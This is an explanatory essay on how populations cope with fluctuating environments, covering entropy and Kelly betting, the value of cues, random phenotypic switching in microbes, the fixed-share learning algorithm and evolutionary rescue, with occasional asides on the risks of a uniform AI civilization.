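Entropy measures how hard an outcome is to predict. It is zero for a certainty and 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. An environment that is in one state 80 percent of the time and in another the remaining 20 percent has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, because its state is easier to guess than a coin toss. Entropy is higher when there are more possible states or when their odds are more even.

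Divergence measures how far one set of odds is from another. Here it compares the real odds of each state with the share of the population suited to that state. It is zero if the two match, grows as they differ more, and is infinite if no member of the population suits a state that can occur.

Writing $x_i$ as $p_i$ times $x_i/p_i$ splits the growth rate into these parts:

$$r = \sum_i p_i \log_2 w_i \;-\; H(p) \;-\; D(p\,\|\,x)$$

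$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad D(p\,\|\,x) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{x_i}$$

The population's mix affects only the divergence, which is never negative. Growth is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when each type's share equals the probability of its state. The yields don't affect the best mix, so a population should keep 20 percent of its members suited to a state with a 20 percent chance even if that state's yield is a tenth of the other's. Kelly found the same result for a gambler betting on horse races, who can ignore the posted odds as long as the track takes no cut.

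If two states occur with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and individuals suited to the current state leave four offspring while the rest die, a population with perfect foresight would grow by 2 bits a generation. Without foresight, some individuals are always suited to the wrong state, and even the best mix loses 0.72 bits, the entropy of the probabilities. It grows by 1.28 bits, or a factor of about 2.43. Four-fifths of the population survive the common state and quadruple, for a factor of 3.2, and the remaining fifth do the same in the rare state, for a factor of 0.8. The geometric mean of these factors, weighted by the probabilities, is again 2.43.

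With an even split, the population doubles every generation whatever happens, growing by exactly 1 bit each time. Its divergence of 0.28 bits is the growth it loses against the best mix. A split of 90 to 10 loses only 0.06 bits, but one of 99 to 1 loses 0.62. If everyone is the common type, the whole population dies the first time the rare state occurs.

### The price of uniformity

Most mismatches are less drastic, and unsuited individuals still leave some offspring. Bergstrom and Lachmann calculate the best mix for this case in *The fitness value of information*. The table uses their formula with the same odds and the same yield of 4 for suited individuals. The uniform population consists entirely of the common type, and growth is in bits per generation.

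| Yield when mismatched | Rare type's share in the best mix | Growth, uniform | Growth, best mix | Cost of uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 1.40 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.94 | 1.31 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 0.27 | 1.28 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 20% | dies out | 1.28 | unlimited |

All five rows have the same environment, with the same entropy. They differ only in how severe a mismatch is, and that alone changes the effect of uniformity from no loss of growth to extinction. A loss of 0.05 bits reduces growth by about 3 percent per generation. A population might not notice this for a long time, but after a hundred generations the mixed population would be about 28 times as large as the uniform one. With a loss of 1 bit, the mixed population doubles relative to the uniform one in every generation.

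*Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025) helps explain why uniformity loses nothing in the top row, by treating each type's yields as a forecast. Yields of 4 in one state and 1 in the other amount to a forecast of four to one, which matches the real odds. The divergence is therefore zero, and a second type would not help. If the mismatched yield is 0.5, the forecast becomes eight to one, which is too high, and a small share of the rare type brings the population back to four to one. The divergence between the real odds and the eight-to-one forecast is 0.05 bits, the same as the loss in the table.

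A simple rule decides whether the first few individuals of a rare type are worth having. Let the rare state have probability $q$, let suited individuals yield $w$, and let mismatched ones yield $m$. Swapping a few common individuals for rare ones raises growth if

$$\frac{q}{m} > \frac{1-q}{w}$$

The left side is the gain in the rare state, weighted by the odds of that state, and the right side is the loss in the common state. Rivoire and Leibler (2010) find the same boundary in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*. Beyond it, a population of one type grows fastest.

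Under this rule, protection against rare dangers is hard to justify. If a state occurs once in a thousand generations and suited individuals yield 4, standing diversity raises long-run growth only if mismatched individuals yield less than about 0.004. A uniform population could lose 99 percent of its members each time the state occurred and still have the highest long-run growth rate, though whether it survived such a loss would depend on how many members it had to begin with. The key quantity for a uniform AI civilization is how much of it would still function in a state for which its design is wrong. An efficient design might be worth losing half its output every so often. But if one state in the list would leave nothing working, no gain in ordinary times can justify uniformity.

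### What a cue is worth

Diversity is a way of coping with ignorance, so a population that knew which environmental state was coming could do without diversity. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann defined the value of a cue to an organism as the largest loss of fitness that natural selection would favor in exchange for the cue. In a later paper with the same title, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) ask how much information a dormant seed receives from the first spring rain.

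In the deadly case, where only suited individuals survive, the answer is a quantity that Shannon had also defined. Mutual information is the amount by which reading a cue $C$ reduces the entropy of the environment $E$ on average:

$$I(E;C) = H(E) - H(E\,|\,C)$$

The earlier argument applies to each reading of a cue that everyone shares. The reading changes the odds of each environment, the best mix of types matches the new odds, and uncertainty then lowers growth only by the entropy that remains. If all mismatched individuals die, the cue therefore raises growth by exactly the mutual information between the cue and the environment. If some of them can survive, it raises growth by at most that much.

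If the odds are still 0.8 and 0.2, a cue that is right 90 percent of the time in both states will indicate the common state in 74 percent of generations, and the common state will then follow 97 percent of the time. The cue will indicate the rare state in the other 26 percent, but the rare state will then follow only 69 percent of the time. The best mix of common-state and rare-state types is 97 to 3 after the first reading and 31 to 69 after the second. The cue reduces the average entropy from 0.72 bits to 0.36, so it is worth about 0.36 bits of growth, which rises from 1.28 bits to 1.64. A perfect cue is worth the full 0.72 and raises growth to 2 bits, because the population can then make every individual in each generation the type that suits the coming state.

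An organism could give up to 22 percent of its yield for the 90 percent cue, or 39 percent for the perfect one, and still do at least as well as it would without the cue. The perfect cue raises the long-run growth factor from 2.43 to 4, or by 65 percent. Behavioural ecologists who go by expected offspring would value it less, because it raises the ordinary average yield from 3.2 to 4, or by only 25 percent.

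Gains in accuracy are worth most when a shared cue is already accurate. A cue that is right 60 percent of the time adds only 0.02 bits, one that is right 80 percent adds 0.18, and one that is right 99 percent adds 0.65. Going from 90 percent to certainty is worth as much as going from 50 percent to 90 percent.

A population can use a cue to replace diversity in two ways. It can adjust its mix after each reading, as above, or it can stay uniform and switch all its members at once. The second is pure plasticity, and it would come naturally to a civilization of identical minds. The next table compares the two for the cue that is right 90 percent of the time, with growth again in bits per generation.

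| Yield when mismatched | Best mix, no cue | Everyone follows the cue | Best mix for each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.70 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 0.01 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.64 |
| 0 | 1.28 | dies out | 1.64 |

If a mismatch is mild, information can replace diversity with little loss, because following the cue together is almost as good as any other strategy, and it is simpler. But when a mismatched individual yields less than about 0.03, a uniform population with a cue that is right 90 percent of the time grows more slowly than a mixed population with no cue. If a mismatch is fatal, the uniform population lasts only until the first wrong reading, which comes after ten generations on average. To avoid this, the population needs either a perfect cue or some individuals who act against it.

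So far each generation's state has been independent of the one before, but droughts and epidemics come in spells, so the past can also be a cue. Suppose the common state lasts 20 generations at a time on average and the rare state lasts five, which keeps the overall odds at 0.8 and 0.2. Knowing the last state is then worth 0.35 bits, nearly as much as the 90 percent cue. Organisms can get this information without a sense organ. In the deadly case, only the type suited to the last state survives, so it is enough for most offspring to be the same type as their parents. The two sources overlap, so the 90 percent cue adds only 0.16 bits for a population that already has this memory.

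*The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed experiment on this kind of memory, using simple self-copying molecules. Weak and strong light would favour different molecules, and the mixture left by one period of light would affect growth in the next. In theory, the molecules' output should rise in proportion to the mutual information between successive periods, provided the mixture fades neither too quickly nor too slowly.

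### When individuals sense for themselves

Rivoire and Leibler point out that each organism senses the environment for itself and makes its own mistakes, whereas a gambler bets all his money according to a single judgment about the next race.

In the deadly case, suppose each individual's cue is still 90 percent accurate but its errors are independent of everyone else's. If all individuals trust their own cues, 90 percent of the population suits the environment in every generation. Growth is then the logarithm of 4 × 0.9, or 1.85 bits. The private cue adds 0.57 bits to growth, compared with 0.36 for a shared cue of the same accuracy. Private errors kill a tenth of the population each generation, whereas a shared cue with the same error rate eventually kills an entire population that follows it uniformly.

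Every individual in this population has the same design and follows the same rule, so the diversity comes from errors in their readings. Rivoire and Leibler find that no deliberate mixing is needed as long as the error rate is below a critical level, which is 20 percent here, the probability of the rare state. Above that level, individuals should sometimes ignore a reading that indicates the rare state. The population as a whole can use more information than any single member has, so it can exceed the limit that holds for shared cues. It still cannot use more information than the environment makes available to everyone. If the signal is already wrong when it reaches the population, individuals who read it accurately will all repeat the error.

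*Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) generalizes the result. Individually sensed signals add more to fitness on average than their mutual information, because selection favours the individuals that happened to sense well. This extra gain requires errors that differ between individuals, so copies of one AI system that all misread the same input would not receive it.

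Recent models of imperfect sensing include individuals' responses to each other as well as to the environment. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* models animals choosing between food sources. When each animal has private information with independent noise, noisier information makes the animals more responsive to it, because their errors average out across the group. If they all had the same public information, they would make the same errors, and the amount of food available to each animal at a changing source would vary.

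A larger population can sense its environment less well than a smaller one. In a mathematical model from Gupta et al. (2026), *Density-dependent growth emerges from Bayesian adaptation of phenotype*, cells estimate the state of their surroundings from signalling molecules, and growth falls with the square of the cells' mismatch with those surroundings. Adding cells at first improves the group's estimate, so each cell grows faster. Above the best population size for sensing, random noise in the estimates begins to dominate and the mismatch increases again.

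A population can also vary in how it senses its environment. Bacteria judge how many others are nearby by releasing and detecting signalling molecules, which is called quorum sensing. *Stochasticity and Environmental Switching Shape Quorum Sensing Evolution in Bacterial Populations* (2026) simulates bacteria with two signalling channels in an environment that switches between two states. When both states are equally common, both channels persist. The channel whose noise is closer to the best level becomes stronger but doesn't eliminate the other. The paper compares this to bet hedging, where the sacrifice is what the bacteria give up to gather information. A population could therefore act uniformly and still protect itself by keeping more than one way of sensing its environment. Because this result comes from a simulation, it is little evidence of how often real bacteria rely on such an arrangement.

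Individuals may also be slow to act on what they sense. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, model cells that switch between two types at a limited rate. When the environment changes, most cells are suddenly the wrong type, and growth drops until enough have switched or the better-suited ones have multiplied. If the overall frequencies of types and environments are fixed, more mutual information between them always means faster growth. But the paper finds that each further gain in information adds less growth than the last, whereas in Kelly's case, where a mismatch is deadly, every bit of information about the environment adds a full bit of growth. This is largely because a mismatched cell in the simplest version of the newer model only grows more slowly, so the first rough information prevents most of the loss.

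### What the formula assumes

The calculations so far assume that sensing takes no resources. Under that assumption, theory shows that extra information can never lower an organism's expected reproductive success if the organism uses it well. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* argues that an organism may do better without information that takes resources to collect. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* cites reviews that find plasticity itself usually reduces fitness only slightly, which suggests that the assumption is a fair approximation for many species.

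The approximation is less accurate for rare dangers. If a deadly state occurs once in a thousand generations, a perfect warning of it is worth only 0.011 bits to a population that already keeps the best mix, so a detector that reduced yield by even 1 percent would lower growth more than its warnings raised it. A uniform population needs the same warning to survive. Giving up diversity therefore makes a warning system far more valuable, but it also removes the protection against the system's failures.

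The formula also assumes that the odds are known. If the population keeps its 80 to 20 mix when the states have become equally likely, growth falls from 1.28 bits to 0.68. About half of the loss comes from the higher entropy, which no mix could avoid, and the rest comes from the divergence between the mix and the new odds. A population can correct this divergence only by learning the new odds, which is a separate problem when the odds keep changing.

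A population that overestimates the accuracy of a useful cue can do worse than if it had ignored the cue, because too few individuals are prepared for when the cue is wrong. Suppose the population believes its shared cue is right 90 percent of the time and chooses its mix accordingly, but the true figure is 60 percent. In the deadly case it grows by 0.96 bits, compared with 1.28 if it had ignored the cue. With the same 90 percent belief, the cue does harm whenever its real accuracy is below about 74 percent, although a population that knew the real accuracy could still gain a little from it.

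A model of malaria parasites shows a similar weakness in elaborate sensing. The parasites can use one or two cues from inside the host to adjust how much they invest in the forms that spread to mosquitoes. In *Malaria parasites can optimize transmission investment by sensing two within-host cues*, the best pair of cues did very well under fixed conditions. But in 1,000 simulations where six features of the infection varied at random, parasites with two cues tended to do worse than parasites with one. The second cue added noise, and a response closely fitted to one set of conditions worked poorly in others.

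A further assumption is that the list of states is complete. If a population has types for two states and a third, unlisted state kills them all, the divergence is infinite, even if the other odds are exactly right. A cue helps only if something in the population responds to it suitably. The list can also be too long. Rivoire and Leibler remark that including the positions of distant stars in the description of an environment would raise its entropy without limit, though those positions don't affect growth. States that require the same response should count as one. The diversity a population needs therefore depends on how many different responses its environment can require, which is close to how Ashby put the question.

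Finally, the formula treats the population as infinitely divisible. Suppose the unlisted state occurs once in a thousand generations and only one individual in a million survives it. This lowers the long-run growth rate by only 0.02 bits, but a population of 100,000 would probably have no survivors. Rivoire and Leibler's growth equation tracks the average population and does not account for this kind of extinction.

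Good information can make this danger worse, because a population that uses it to grow as fast as possible suffers rarer but larger losses. With no cue, the best mix in the deadly case never shrinks by more than a fifth in one generation. With the 90 percent cue, the fastest-growing mix keeps only 3 percent of its members ready for the rare state after a reassuring reading. About once in fifty generations that reading is false, and the population loses 89 percent of its members. With a 99 percent cue, this happens once in 500 generations and the loss is 99 percent.

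*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* notes that gamblers and investors often find Kelly's bets too risky and stake only a fraction of them. A population can do the same by keeping 10 percent of its members ready for the rare state after a reassuring reading, instead of 3 percent. This lowers growth by 0.04 bits and reduces the loss after a false reading from 89 percent to 60 percent. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) extends Kelly's analysis to single bets and limited runs of bets, where a gambler must make the same choice between growth and risk. In the simulations in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026), large populations converged on the mix that grows fastest, while small ones evolved towards mixes that were more likely to survive.

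## Environments whose odds change over time

Kelly's formula gives the best mix of types when the odds of each state are known and stay the same. But many environments remain in one state for a long time and then switch to another. Bacteria may go for weeks without meeting an antibiotic and then live with one for several days. Their chance of meeting an antibiotic the next day is low before treatment and high during it, so a mix that suits one period is wrong for the other. A population has to keep adjusting its mix, and it can do so even if none of its members can sense the state of the environment.

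### How often to switch at random

Genetically identical bacteria can belong to different types, because a gene may be on in some cells and off in others. A cell can pass its type on for several generations. Kardar (2007) explains that a cell contains only small numbers of the proteins that control such genes, so chance fluctuations sometimes flip it from one type to another. Most flips turn a suited cell into an unsuited one, but they keep a few cells ready for the next change in the environment.

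In 2005 the physicists Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler calculated the best rate for these random flips. Their model has one cell type suited to each state of the environment. In the simplest case, the environment has two states, each lasting an average time $\tau$. Suited cells grow at rate $f$ and unsuited cells at the lower rate $f-\Delta$. Cells of either type switch to the other at rate $H$, whatever the environment's current state.

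During a long stretch in one state, the suited type takes over almost completely. It keeps producing unsuited cells at rate $H$, and they fall behind at rate $\Delta$, so they level off at a share of about $H/\Delta$. When the environment changes, this small minority becomes the suited type and has to multiply until it dominates. If stretches are long and switching is slow, the long-run growth rate is approximately

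$$\Lambda \approx f - H - \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{\Delta}{2H}$$

The first term is the growth rate of a population whose cells always suit the environment. The second is the cost of diversity, from cells that switch to the wrong type. The third is the cost of the delay after each change, averaged over the stretch. (The 2 is there because cells that switch shortly after the change contribute about as many descendants as those that were ready beforehand.)

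Setting the slope with respect to $H$ to zero gives

$$H^* = \frac{1}{\tau}$$

Cells should therefore switch types at the same rate as the environment changes. Doubling the switching rate shortens the delay by the same amount however high the rate already is, but it also doubles the growth lost to diversity, which eventually outweighs the gain. A larger disadvantage $\Delta$ increases the loss at each change but doesn't affect how often cells should switch, as long as growth is fast enough for the suited type to take over before the next change.

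Suppose each state lasts 1,000 hours on average and $\Delta$ is 1 per hour. The table gives the losses per stretch in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A loss of 1 nat leaves a population smaller by a factor of about 2.7.

| Cells switching per hour | Loss from diversity | Loss from delay | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
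| 0.001% | 0.01 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

The best rate is 0.1 percent an hour. Switching ten times too often loses 6.7 nats more per stretch than the best rate does, while switching ten times too seldom loses only 1.4 more. A very large population that is unsure how often its environment changes should therefore risk switching too slowly rather than too often. A small one can't safely do this, because at the slowest rate in the table only one cell in 100,000 is ready for the change.

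With more than two states, the best rate of switching from type $j$ to type $i$ is the probability that state $i$ comes after state $j$, divided by the average duration of state $j$. Growth then also falls by the entropy of these transitions, because the next state is uncertain. In this approximation, growth depends only on the average durations and the transition probabilities, not on how much the durations vary. Thattai and van Oudenaarden studied a similar model numerically in 2004, and Kardar notes that they too found growth to be highest when cells switch about as often as the environment changes.

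### When a sensor is worth having

Cells could also sense the environment and switch to the suited type when it changes. They would avoid the cost of diversity, but they would have to maintain the sensor all the time. Let $c$ be the growth rate they lose by maintaining it, $H_m$ the rate at which they respond to a change, and $I$ the entropy of the transitions. If all states last equally long on average, Kussell and Leibler found that sensing beats the best random switching when

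$$c < \frac{1}{\tau}\left[1 + \ln\frac{\Delta\tau}{2} - \ln\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{H_m}\right) + I\right]$$

In the example above, suppose that suited cells grow at a rate of 1 per hour and that cells with a sensor respond at the same rate. The sensor is then worth having only if it slows growth by less than about 0.65 percent. If the environment changes every 100 hours instead, the limit rises to about 4 percent. A sensor is also more valuable when the next state is less certain. With ten states instead of two, each equally likely to follow any other, the limit for 1,000-hour stretches rises from 0.65 to 0.87 percent.

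Kardar concludes that if changes are slow or predictable enough, "it is better to switch by chance than by ...". The model assumes that the sensor is always right. If signals are sometimes false, organisms can respond to them with a certain probability instead of every time. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* cites a game-theoretic model in which this strategy could outcompete switching that ignored signals.

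### Generalism and tracking

The matching rule fails when growth is slow compared with changes in the environment. *Exact results for the evolution of stochastic switching* (2010) derives conditions in which cells do best by never switching. It also finds that a slight change in conditions can make the best switching rate jump from zero to a substantial level.

Yang, Kocher and Dill (2025), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments*, explain when switching helps by dividing growth into two parts. Generalism is the growth a population would have if its mix of types were unrelated to the current state. Tracking is the extra growth it gets because each type is more common when it is useful. For types $a$ and $b$, suited to states $A$ and $B$, the long-run growth rate is

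$$\underbrace{\bar{x}\,\bar{g}_a + (1-\bar{x})\,\bar{g}_b}_{\text{generalism}} \;+\; \underbrace{\pi_A\pi_B\,(x_A - x_B)\,\Delta_g}_{\text{tracking}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average share of type $a$, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are its average shares during states $A$ and $B$. The environment spends fractions $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ of its time in the two states. The growth rates of types $a$ and $b$, averaged over the environment, are $\bar{g}_a$ and $\bar{g}_b$, and $\Delta_g$ is the sum of the suited type's growth advantage in each state.

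Yang and colleagues calculate the best switching rates for an environment that spends a quarter of its time in state $A$. If suited cells grow at a rate of 1,000 and unsuited cells at −1,000, the best switching rates match the environment's, as Kussell and Leibler found. If the rates are 1 and −1, type $b$ grows at 0.5 on average and type $a$ shrinks at 0.5. The population then does best if type $b$ cells never switch, in which case type $a$ disappears.

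But if type $a$ grows at 5 in state $A$ instead of 1, both types average 0.5. Generalism is then 0.5 for any mix, so any tracking raises growth without lowering generalism. If type $a$ makes up 60 percent of the population on average in state $A$ and 40 percent in state $B$, tracking adds 0.3, for a total of 0.8. The population grows faster than either type would alone, without any cell sensing its environment.

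With random switching, the mix of cell types tracks the environment most at an intermediate switching rate. If cells rarely switch, selection nearly eliminates one type, leaving few cells of that type to respond when conditions change. If they switch very fast, the mix stays almost constant because switching reverses the changes made by selection. Tracking also adds little if the environment is nearly always in one state or changes too quickly for the population to follow.

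An opponent could exploit that last limit. In a model of drug resistance, Yang and colleagues show that doctors could switch a drug on and off too quickly for a pathogen to track, and could choose the fraction of time on the drug that most reduces the pathogen's generalism. Doctors have already tried rapidly alternating drugs against cancer, with mixed results. The model has only two types of cell, so it cannot establish why some of these treatments failed, but it shows that a strategy tuned to one rate of change is vulnerable to anyone who can alter that rate.

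### Three experiments with microbes

Antibiotics often fail to kill a few bacteria that have no genetic resistance. These survivors are called persisters, and the populations that grow from them are as sensitive to the drug as the original population was. In 2004 Nathalie Balaban and colleagues tested whether persisters were already different before the drug arrived. They recorded single cells of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* growing under a microscope in narrow grooves, which kept each cell's descendants in a line. They then added the antibiotic ampicillin for about five hours, washed it out, and traced the survivors back through the recording. All the persisters they observed had been growing slowly, or not at all, before the drug was added.

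Persisters are rare in ordinary *E. coli*, so the team used mutant strains that produce more of them. One strain, *hipA7*, has over a thousand times as many. Ampicillin killed its normal cells with a characteristic time of 25 minutes, compared with six hours for its persisters. In fresh food without the drug, normal cells took about 40 minutes to start growing and persisters took about 14 hours. The persisters' better survival therefore came with a serious disadvantage in good conditions, as expected in a bet hedge.

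*hipA7* persisters formed when the bacteria ran out of food, so they partly depended on a cue, although they returned to growth at random. In another strain, *hipQ*, persisters appeared continually while the population was growing, which is closer to the random switching in Kussell and Leibler's model. Ordinary *E. coli* seemed to produce both kinds. These observations show that the variety exists before the danger, but not why it evolved. In *Survival in Fluctuating Environments*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gore warns that such variety may be a side effect or may have evolved for another purpose, such as self-sacrifice that helps related cells.

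Murat Acar and colleagues tested the effect of the switching rate more directly in 2008, using yeast engineered to switch at random between two types. One type made an enzyme needed to produce uracil, a building block of RNA, so it grew faster when the food lacked uracil. The other type didn't make the enzyme, and it grew faster when the food contained a chemical that the enzyme turns into a poison. A strain that switched quickly between the types grew more than one that switched slowly when the environment changed often, and less when it changed rarely.

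This result supports the theory's central claim that the better switching rate depends on how fast the environment changes. But the experiment used only two strains, so it could not identify the best rate or show that it equals the rate of environmental change. Later researchers built yeast strains that switched a uracil gene on and off quickly, slowly or not at all. The switchers did better when the environment changed at about the rate they switched, but genetic mutants did better when the environment was stable or changed faster than the strains switched.

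In both yeast experiments the researchers built the switch. But in 2009 Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues reported that random switching had evolved in the laboratory in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They moved 12 populations back and forth between shaken and still tubes of broth. At each move they started the next population from a single colony that looked different from the last founder, which constantly selected for new forms.

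At first, each new form required a new mutation. In 2 of the 12 populations, a genotype then evolved that switched rapidly at random between colony forms. It could produce a different form in every round without mutating again, and it persisted. The team sequenced one of these genotypes and found nine mutations that its ancestor lacked. The last was enough to cause rapid switching, but it was beneficial only because of some of the earlier ones.

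The experiment answers part of Gore's objection, because the switching evolved under selection for it. It also shows how much can depend on history, since the other ten populations faced the same rewards and did not evolve a bet-hedging switch. The experimenters had selected for novelty far more consistently than most natural environments do.

### Learning when the best option changes

A forecaster who consults several advisers has much the same problem as a population with several types, because the best adviser may change without warning. In 1998 the computer scientists Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published the fixed-share algorithm to address this problem. In each round, every adviser assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the forecaster uses a weighted average of these probabilities. Under logarithmic loss, a forecast's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability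 it gave to the actual outcome.

The algorithm adjusts the weights in two steps. If option $i$ had weight $w_i$ and gave probability $p_i$ to the outcome, its weight becomes

$$v_i = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}$$

This rewards options that forecast well. Each option then gives up a small share $\alpha$ of its weight, which the algorithm divides equally among the other $n-1$ options:

$$w_i' = (1-\alpha)\,v_i + \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j$$

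A population can carry out the same calculation by reproducing. If $w_i$ is the share of type $i$ and $p_i$ is its growth factor, natural selection performs the first step and random switching performs the second.

Take 10 options and 1,000 rounds, and compare the algorithm with an ideal forecaster who knows in advance which option to follow and when to change, and who changes five times. The best share is about 0.5 percent, or 5 changes divided by the 999 opportunities for one. With $T$ rounds and $k$ changes, the algorithm's extra loss is at most

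$$\ln n + k\ln(n-1) + k\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

The first term, 2.3 nats, comes from not knowing which of the ten options to start with. The second, 11.0 nats, comes from not knowing which of the other nine to choose at each change. The last two terms total 31.5 nats and come from not knowing when the changes will happen. The sum is about 45 nats over 1,000 rounds, or 0.045 per round. For a population with ten types, this would mean at most about 4.4 percent less growth per generation than if every member had been the best type in each of the six stretches.

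Kussell and Leibler assume that the environment changes according to fixed probabilities. The bound for fixed share holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent, so it is more useful when those probabilities change. But someone still has to choose the share. A share ten times too large raises the limit on the extra loss from 45 nats to 79, while one ten times too small raises it only to 52. The penalty is lopsided in the same way in the bacterial model. More frequent changes also weaken the guarantee. With 50 changes and a share of 0.5 percent, the limit is about 380 nats.

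Without the sharing step, an option that has done badly for a long time may regain weight far too late. Suppose one option gives a probability of 0.9 to each outcome that occurs for 500 rounds and another gives 0.1, and then they swap. By then the second option's weight is smaller by a factor of 9 to the power of 500, and it needs another 500 rounds to catch up. The forecaster loses about 1,100 nats more than one who switched options at the right time. With a share of 0.5 percent, the second option's weight never falls much below one part in 2,000, so it can overtake the first in four rounds.

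Without sharing, an option whose weight reaches zero can never return, because each update multiplies its old weight. A weight falls to zero in a single round if the option gave zero probability to what happened. Rounding can also reduce a weight to zero. The smallest positive number in a computer's usual format is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and the losing option's weight in the example would fall below that after about 340 rounds. In the equation that Yang and colleagues use for cells, a type that has died out can likewise return only through switching or mutation, because selection changes its share $x$ at a rate proportional to $x(1-x)$, which is zero when $x$ is zero.

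A uniform AI civilization would give every design but one a weight of zero. To bring back a stored design, it would have to decide to do so and then build enough copies. The fixed-share algorithm, by contrast, returns some weight to every option in every round, including options that have performed badly for centuries.

### How small populations lose the minority type

An algorithm can give an option any weight, however small, but a small population may have no members of its rarest type. Random switching can create members of that type later, but they may come too late if the environment changes first and the common type dies quickly.

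*Stochastic Switching Induced Adaptation in a Starved Escherichia coli Population* reports that a population relying on random switching to survive had to start with more cells when the cells switched more slowly.

The growth rate that the matching rule maximizes is therefore an incomplete guide to survival. Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues cite a study by Dávila-Romero, Cao-García and Dinis (2026) as part of the evidence for this. Simulations in *Pareto-optimal trade-off for phenotypic switching of populations in a stochastic environment* (2022) also suggest that the variance of growth is closely connected to the chance of extinction. Some strategies reduce this variance noticeably with almost no loss of average growth.

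Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues simulated populations limited to 100 individuals in an environment that was good half the time. One type of individual multiplied quickly in good spells and died quickly in bad ones, and the other did both slowly. Average growth was highest when about 80 percent of offspring were the fast type, but the risk of extinction was lowest when almost none were. When the share of fast offspring could evolve, it settled between these two values.

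Their explanation starts from how long a bad spell must last to kill everyone. A population of $N$ individuals that shrinks at rate $\lambda$ needs a time of about $\ln N/\lambda$ to fall to its last member. Long spells are exponentially rarer than short ones, so if bad spells last one unit of time on average, the extinction rate is roughly proportional to

$$N^{-1/\lambda}$$

By this estimate, when a population shrinks at a rate of 1, a tenfold increase in its size makes extinction ten times rarer. If it shrinks half as fast, the same increase makes extinction a hundred times rarer. Size and caution therefore each make the other more effective at preventing extinction. In large populations, extinction is so rare that the faster-growing mix wins, which is why the larger simulated populations evolved the riskier mix.

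The simulations restarted with a new population after each extinction, and the averages covered many such runs. Cautious mixes did well partly because runs that had them lasted longer. A single civilization could not restart after extinction, so its designers would have to choose caution in advance. They might also divide the population. Libby and Ratcliff find that a population split into several groups, with some movement between them, can be less likely to go extinct when the environment changes unpredictably. The split also makes it easier for slow switching to evolve, since a group that has lost its minority type may get it back from another.

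### States nobody has listed

Random switching and fixed share only redistribute a population among its existing types, so they cannot help against a new state if none of those types suits it. The population then survives only if some members happen to carry a useful variation, or if a useful mutation arises before the population dies out. Biologists call such survival evolutionary rescue.

Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt published the standard model in 1995. A sudden change moves the best value of some trait away from the population's average, and the population shrinks while natural selection moves the average towards the new best value. Let $d_t$ be the remaining distance after $t$ generations, $V$ the variance of the trait, and $\omega$ the width of the curve that relates the trait to success. If a perfectly adjusted population has growth factor $\hat{W}$, the actual growth factor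 is

$$\bar{W}_t = \hat{W}\exp\left(-\frac{d_t^2}{2(\omega^2+V)}\right)$$

The distance then shrinks by a constant proportion in each generation:

$$d_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{h^2V}{\omega^2+V}\right)d_t$$

Here $h^2$ is the heritability, the fraction of the variation that offspring can inherit. The population falls until the distance is small enough for the growth factor to exceed 1, and then it recovers. In the model, a population with any heritable variation always recovers eventually, because the equations allow it to shrink to a fraction of an individual. Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore set a critical size, below which chance would probably drive the population extinct. The population is likely to survive only if it adapts fast enough to stay above that size.

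The table shows a population of 10,000 that grows by 20 percent a generation when perfectly adjusted. Distances are in standard deviations of the trait, and the curve has a width of 3.

| Initial distance | Heritability | Generations of decline | Lowest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 9 | about 3,200 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 19 | about 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | about 190 |
| 5 | 0 | no recovery | below 1 after 9 generations |

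A change of 3 standard deviations kills about two-thirds of the population before it recovers. A change of 5 standard deviations reduces it to a handful of individuals, which would probably die out by chance. Doubling the heritability leaves about 35 times as many survivors at the lowest point. A population of exact copies corresponds to the last row, because it has no inherited differences for selection to act on.

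The model assumes that useful variation already exists and only has to become more common. If it doesn't exist, survival depends heavily on the number of births during the decline. Suppose one newborn in a million carries a mutation that allows it to thrive, and one in five of these mutants founds a lasting lineage. A population of 10 million that shrinks by 10 percent a generation will produce another 90 million newborns before it disappears, so rescue is almost certain. If it shrinks by 90 percent a generation, it will produce only about 1.1 million, and the chance of rescue is about 20 percent. For a population of 10,000 that shrinks by 10 percent a generation, the chance is under 2 percent.

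Random switching might help a population find new solutions as well as keep old ones. In the simulations in *Phenotypic Switching Can Speed up Microbial Evolution*, occasional switching cut the average time to adapt by a factor of about 100 when one birth in 100,000 produced a mutation. Very frequent switching did not give this advantage. The simulations did not include a population shrinking towards extinction, so they are only indirect evidence about whether switching can save such a population.

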